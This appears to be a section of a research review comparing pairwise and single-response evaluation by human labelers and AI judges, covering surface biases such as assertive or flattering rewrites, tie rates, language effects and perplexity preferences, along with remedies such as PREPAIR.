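Other recent studies use both methods, but the results from the two can't be compared directly. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026), three people saw 50 pairs of stories and scored both stories in each, but the side-by-side comparisons used a different set of 30 pairs. In *Frankentext* (2025), a study of stories that language models stitch together from random fragments of text, people evaluated 30 stories singly and compared 20 pairs, but they judged different qualities in each task.

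In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged direct AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. The AI answers may have been easier to read, but they could also have been more complete or polite, and nobody rated them alone.

None of these studies manipulated ease or reported how well a direct measure of it predicted people's judgments. The table lists the closest substitute in each.

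| Study | Did people rate and compare the same items? | Closest substitute for ease |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes, in separate groups | Length and vocabulary |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, the same people did both | None, since the items were paintings |
| Song and colleagues | Yes, the same people did both | Length of the passage |
| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Yes, but with both responses in view | Ratings of coherence, complexity and verbosity |
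| Singh and colleagues | No, the pairs differed | Ratings of craft and coherence |
| *Frankentext* | No, they judged different qualities | Judgments of coherence |
| *Too Good to Be Real?* | No, they only compared | How human-like the answer seemed |

### Remedies tried with human labelers

Developers have tried several changes to pairwise labeling that might limit the influence of ease. They usually made these changes to improve the labels in general, so the results don't show whether the influence of ease fell.

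One option is to have labelers rate both responses before they choose, as Wang and colleagues did for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Bansal and colleagues found much weaker agreement, but the two results aren't comparable, because the HelpSteer2 ratings already involved comparison and the published preferences are averages that exclude outlying judgments.

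A labeler who has just rated one response 4 and the other 3 may also feel obliged to choose the 4. Her choice would then give ease the same weight as her ratings did, so rating first helps only if that weight was small. To test this remedy, researchers would need to have a random half of the labelers choose without rating first, and include responses whose ease and quality they had varied.

The HelpSteer2 data do let us compare choices with ratings for one other possible bias, a preference for the second response. Annotators chose the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They rated the second more helpful in 39.3% and the first in 33.9%. The preference was about as large in the ratings as in the choices, so choosing didn't seem to strengthen it. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favored whatever they read last.

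A tie option is easier to add, and it could keep ease from deciding close comparisons. But annotators in Bansal and colleagues' study had a tie option, and the ratings and choices still favored opposite responses in 14.2% of pairs. Ties also reduce the training data, because developers usually leave tied pairs out when they train a Bradley–Terry reward model. Doing so in that study would discard 30.9% of the pairs.

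How often people use a tie option could depend on how their employers train them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons without a tie option. One company's annotators did most of the tasks and tended to call a response "better", while another's did the multilingual tasks and more often called it only "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier and produced smaller differences between responses. They didn't measure how easy the responses were to process or have anyone rate responses alone.

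Labelers could also judge accuracy and readability in separate tasks. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of methods for evaluating generated text, reports that this makes people's judgments of different criteria less correlated. A labeler who hasn't just scored readability may be less likely to let a smooth style raise her accuracy score. Separate tasks cost more, and they don't help a labeler who can't tell whether a claim is true.

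Putting several criteria on the same form is cheaper but may work less well. When Singh and colleagues had people score two stories on five criteria, agreement was low, ranging from 0.04 for originality to 0.23 for craft. On average, though, stories by models that received all their instructions at once scored 0.53 points higher on structure and coherence than stories by models that received them in stages, but only 0.19 points higher on originality. People apparently distinguished between criteria to some extent, even though they disagreed about individual stories.

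*Too Good to Be Real?* shows a sharper separation between judgments, since people often preferred the answer they considered less human-like. But they answered both questions on the same form, and the researchers warn that one question may have influenced the answer to the other. Human-likeness is also easier to distinguish from preference than readability is from accuracy, because people are more likely to believe a text they find easy to read.

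Marking errors side by side, as Song and colleagues' translators did, is probably the most promising of these remedies. The second text still helps translators find errors, but they don't have to form an overall preference, because the score comes from the number and severity of the errors they mark. A slightly clumsy sentence therefore counts against a translation only if the translator marks it. This method works best when there is something to check against, such as the original text of a translation. A labeler evaluating advice about drug interactions would need a reliable source instead. Marking errors also takes time. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing between two translations costs about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time.

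## Do AI judges show more surface bias when they compare?

Developers often replace human labelers with AI judges, which are language models that score or compare responses. These judges are easier to test under both protocols than people are, because the same judge can score thousands of responses one at a time and then compare them in pairs. An AI judge also normally starts each task with no memory of the last one, so its single scores come closer to separate evaluation than a person's do.

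These tests are only indirect evidence about ease, though. An AI judge may favor confident or polished writing because people preferred such writing in its training data, or because it gives higher scores to text it assigns a high probability. Neither explanation involves a feeling of ease, so people may respond to comparison differently. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) states that comparison increases bias toward verbosity and tone in people as well as in AI judges, but its claim about people seems to rely on Payne (1976), a study of how people search for information when making complex decisions.

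The results still matter to developers who train models on labels from AI judges.

### Confident, dense and flattering rewrites

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant changes in wording affect comparisons more than scores given to one response at a time. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, with responses from six older language models and four open-weight judges, two small and two large. They first recorded which of two responses each judge preferred. Then they had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its factual claims, including false ones. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten response.

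| Change to the losing response | Flips with single scores | Flips with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| More prolix | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Tripathi and colleagues argue that comparison amplifies small differences in tone and style, and that it produces a winner even when two responses are nearly equal in quality. Larger judges were not reliably more resistant. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model flipped in 38% of comparisons and the 3-billion-parameter one in 33%, but among the Qwen models the larger flipped less often.

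The averages are similar even though the three kinds of wording are very different, so some flips may have come from the rewriting itself. A newer model rewrote responses by much weaker ones and may have tidied their prose. Tripathi and colleagues don't report a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how many flips happen without added confidence or flattery. Such tidying can't explain the gap between the two protocols, because both used the same kinds of rewrites, but it makes it less certain that the judges were responding to something irrelevant.

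The result for prolix wording is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that comparison magnifies a preference for ease. The rewriting instructions asked o3-mini to use dense language, advanced vocabulary and intricate sentences while keeping any errors. In one example, it changed the incorrect answer "The total money earned by the bus is $40" to a sentence containing "the computed cumulative revenue amassed by the bus ultimately equates to $40". Most people would find the second version harder to read. If comparison had magnified a preference for ease, it should have made prolix responses less likely to win. Instead, they gained about as much from comparison as assertive ones did. These judges apparently became more responsive to surface features in general, including one that makes a text harder to read.

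### How much of the gap comes from ties?

Tripathi and colleagues also gave the judges pairs of responses that were supposed to be equally good. Each prompt contained a question and three formatting rules, and both responses followed all three. When the judges scored each response separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When they compared the two directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although the instructions allowed ties.

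This difference could produce many of the extra flips by itself. Suppose a judge values one response at 5.2 and the other at 5.0, and rewriting the second in more assertive wording adds 0.3. The second response is now worth 5.3, so it wins the comparison. If the judge has to give whole-number scores, all three values round to 5 and nothing flips, even though the judge gives wording the same weight.

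It is hard to tell how often this happened. Tripathi and colleagues computed each score as an average of the numbers from 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the judge gave each number. Such averages are almost never exactly equal, so a tie rate near 90% suggests that they rounded the scores, but they don't describe how. They also don't report tie rates for MT-Bench, where they counted the flips. A fairer comparison would leave out ties and measure how often the rewritten response wins the remaining pairs. If single scores produced a winner in only 10 of 100 pairs, but the assertive version won 9 of those 10, the judge would have a very strong preference for assertive wording, even though it rarely affected the result.

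Giving both versions the same score isn't always right, either. In one published example, the question is whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year, and the answer must not contain "yes" or "no". The assertive version contains "no" twice, so it breaks a rule that the original follows. A judge that scored the two equally would have missed this, though one example can't show how common such errors are.

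Another experiment, by Tripathi and colleagues, is less open to these objections because one response was clearly better. It followed all three formatting rules, while the other broke one, two or three of them. With neutral wording, the two large judges usually ranked the better response higher, both in comparisons and with single scores. When the worse response was assertive, accuracy fell sharply in comparisons, especially if that response broke only one or two rules, but remained stable with single scores.

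Ties can't easily explain this, because a tie doesn't count as a correct ranking and would lower the measured accuracy of single scores. Greater noise in the comparisons can't easily explain it either, because it would also have reduced accuracy when the wording was neutral. The judges seem to have given assertiveness more weight relative to quality when they compared, so comparing seems to have magnified the effect of a surface feature, though not of processing ease.

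However, quality was unusually easy to judge in isolation in this experiment. A judge can check a response against three formatting rules without seeing another response, so comparison could add little except a contrast in tone. Under the evaluability hypothesis, comparison should help judges assess quality least in cases like this.

Scores can also resist changes in wording because they are insensitive to differences in quality. In a further test, Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models on MT-Bench, made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, and ranked all six again. These models rose considerably when the judges compared responses and much less when they gave single scores. But the stability of the single-score ranking isn't much use if the ranking was wrong to begin with, and it had placed GPT-4, probably the best of the six, among the lowest three.

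AI judges vary in how often they call ties. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), four newer judges compared texts and could answer that both were good or both were bad. Nemotron-3-Ultra used one of these options in 22% of comparisons, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano in 58%, and MiniMax-M3 in 93%, nearly always to call both texts bad. Many of the texts were poor, and some were nonsense, so these rates aren't comparable with those of Tripathi and colleagues. But they suggest that the judge, the wording of the options and the texts can affect how often small differences decide a label.

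### Pairs built to mislead

An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), found that comparison could make AI judges less accurate. It used 319 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse response looks good but doesn't do what the prompt asked. It also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

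| Judge | Misleading pairs, single scores | Misleading pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, single scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

When GPT-3.5 compared misleading pairs, it chose the right response less than half the time, so it favored the wrong response rather than guessing at random. When it scored each response separately, it was right about half the time, so a change in noise alone can't easily explain the gap.

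The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, or six pairs out of 319, which could easily be chance. Stronger judges may be better at focusing on quality when they compare, although the large judges in the study by Tripathi and colleagues show that size alone doesn't guarantee this. GPT-4o's high accuracy also leaves less room for a difference, so the gap might be larger on harder pairs.

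Comparison was more accurate for all four judges on ordinary pairs. Part of this advantage probably comes from ties, because the judges gave whole-number scores on MT-Bench and two responses could easily get the same score. Jeong and colleagues checked this with 358 other pairs, using weighted scores and no ties. Comparison was still more accurate, but GPT-4o's advantage was 3.6 points instead of 17, and GPT-3.5's was 12 points.

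Higher accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show that a judge gives surface features less weight. Suppose the more polished response is the better one in 80 of 100 ordinary pairs. A judge that considered only polish would be right 80% of the time, but wrong on every pair in which the worse response had deliberately been given more polish. A judge that relied more on polish when comparing could therefore improve on ordinary pairs and get worse on misleading ones, which is the pattern in the table. Less noise or more information about quality could also explain the improvement, and these accuracy figures can't show which explanation is correct.

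None of these protocol comparisons used a judge released after 2025, and some of the judges are much older. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests several biases in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but it uses only pairwise comparison, so it can't show whether the gap between protocols has continued to shrink.

### Analyzing each response before comparing

Jeong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain its comparisons of misleading pairs and examined 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but chose it anyway, so the problem was often how it weighed the flaw. Some of the human labels are debatable, though. One prompt asked for a witty headline about spinach and intelligence, and the judge was marked wrong for preferring "Spinach It To Win" to "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another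 Leafy Green?"

Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyze each response without seeing the other. The judge then picks a winner using both responses and both analyses. In one case, the prompt asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One response described a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other listed many applications. When GPT-3.5 analyzed both responses together, it preferred the list because it covered more. When it analyzed the list alone, it noted that the prompt had asked for a single example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

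On the misleading pairs, PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4o improved by only 0.3 points, since it had little bias to correct. On ordinary pairs, accuracy changed by less than a point for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but fell by about 3 points for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.

Analyzing each response without seeing the other seems to have helped the weaker judges. When Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 analyze each response with both in view, it reached only 37.6%. Asking it to reason before choosing, without separate analyses, lowered its accuracy to 31.7%. If people behave like GPT-3.5, having labelers rate both responses before choosing may not be enough, and developers would need to hide the second response until the labeler has finished assessing the first. But people may behave differently, and they would remember the first response while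 assessing the second.

PREPAIR adds a step for each response, but a developer can save each analysis and reuse it whenever the same response appears in another pair.

### When a second response helps

Comparison looks more useful in studies that use harder questions about quality. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties. Native speakers graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency, tone and whether their facts were right for the local context. Eight AI judges then graded responses from a test set of 1,766 pairs, either one at a time or two together. Whitehouse and colleagues inferred the winner of each pair from the two grades, allowing ties, so the judges never had to choose one.

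The judges' grades implied the same result as the human grades (a win, a loss or a tie) in 37% to 45% of pairs when they saw one response at a time, and in 50% to 59% when they saw both. Every judge improved by at least 10 percentage points. The grades themselves also became more accurate. This design isolates the effect of seeing a second response from the other changes that pairwise labeling may bring, because the judges did not choose between the responses and could still give ties.

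The judges may have lacked a standard when they saw only one response. Whitehouse and colleagues tried to supply a standard by showing them three graded answers to other prompts, but this changed agreement on the winner by less than 3 points in either direction. Another answer to the same prompt evidently gave the judges something that these examples did not. A detailed grading guide raised agreement by an average of 2.5 points when judges saw one response and by about 1 point when they saw two, which also suggests that the second response already served as a standard.

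The human grades used as the standard favored side-by-side AI judging to some extent, because the native speakers had also seen both responses when they graded them. Comparing the responses may have affected their grades, and an AI judge that also sees both could match those grades partly for that reason. If comparison had made people and AI judges more responsive to smooth writing in the same way, that effect would have counted as better accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues didn't vary surface features independently of quality, so their results can't rule this out.

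He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, got the opposite result with a different test. They had a Llama model score responses from 0 to 9, either singly or in pairs, and trained a language model on preferences derived from the scores. The model trained on single scores averaged 43.5 across five benchmarks, and the one trained on paired scores averaged 41.5, up from 34.0 before this training. The researchers suspect that seeing two responses overloaded the judge. They didn't measure surface bias, and a 2-point difference could have many causes. But a protocol that agrees better with human grades won't necessarily produce better training data.

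Single scores also have weaknesses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites Raina and colleagues (2024) for the finding that adversarial responses fool AI judges more easily when the judges score one response at a time. This seems to conflict with the results of Jeong and colleagues, so the effect probably depends on how someone tries to mislead the judge.

### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

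A comparison can also remove a bias completely if the bias affects both responses equally. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave AI judges and reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. The judges' average scores differed by about half a point on a five-point scale, depending only on the language. Languages with less text on the web, such as Hindi and Hebrew, generally got higher scores than English, French or Italian.

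Yet the evaluators usually ranked the better of two responses higher, with accuracy often above 90%. Both responses in a pair were in the same language, so any bonus for the language canceled out, like the prompt-only term c(x) in a reward model's scores. For example, one reward model correctly ranked two responses to a loaded question about free speech in both English and Ukrainian. But it gave the worse response −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with a fixed cutoff could block the English version and accept the Ukrainian one. With a single cutoff, the share of responses that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

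This supports using differences between scores, but not necessarily showing a judge two responses at once. The reward models scored each response separately, and subtracting those scores was enough to remove the shared bonus. Similarly, any bonus for ease of reading cancels under either protocol if two responses to a prompt are equally easy to read. If one is easier, the difference remains, and comparing them side by side could still magnify it.

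*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a bias that affects the two responses differently. Judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, one in English and the other in another language, with instructions to disregard the language. Most still leaned toward the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results varied. Aya Expanse 32B almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus 14B almost always favored the other language.

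The two studies don't establish a preference reversal, because they used different material and mostly different judges. Single scores were lower for English in one, and comparisons favored English in the other. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which single scores were higher for widely used languages, so the direction of the bias isn't settled even for single scores. Testing for a reversal would require giving the same judge the same answers under both protocols.

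### Do judges prefer probable text?

Perplexity, which rises with a text's average surprisal per token, is the closest thing to processing ease that researchers have measured in studies of AI judges. A judge that prefers low-perplexity text therefore prefers more probable text, which resembles typicality bias in people.

AI judges seem to favor low-perplexity text when they score responses one at a time. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave better scores to low-perplexity summaries, and did so more strongly than experts did. GPT-4 also gave lower scores to summaries of high-perplexity articles, while experts' scores showed no such pattern. The second result is stronger evidence of bias, because GPT-4 was supposed to judge only the summary.

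AI judges also tend to prefer the lower-perplexity answer when they compare two. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference for an answer and how much higher its perplexity was than the other answer's. The language of the answers still made a difference when perplexity was held constant, particularly for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Their perplexity measure is somewhat noisy because they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers to match the judge's usual style before calculating it.

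*Hacking Generative Perplexity* found a much higher correlation, but it compared text generators instead of individual answers. Among 12 trained generators, those whose text had lower perplexity also ranked higher in Nemotron-3-Ultra's comparisons, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation fell to 0.46 when the study added four crude programs that were designed to exploit perplexity scores and produced word lists or repeated themselves. The judge was therefore not simply choosing the most probable text. Among ordinary generators, lower perplexity may just go with better grammar, which a judge should reward.

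The relationship between surprisal and reward scores can change direction depending on how researchers group the data. Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured the total surprisal of each response instead of the average. Languages with higher total surprisal received higher reward scores, but within a single language, chat responses with higher total surprisal mostly received lower scores. The second result could partly reflect length, since longer responses usually have more total surprisal.

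These figures can't show whether comparison strengthens the preference for probable text. They come from different judges, texts and measures, and a correlation across 12 generators isn't comparable to one across thousands of answers. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by running the experiment proposed for human labelers on an AI judge and estimating how much weight it gives to perplexity as well as ease. To separate the two, they would need some rewrites that people find easier to read but that are no more probable.
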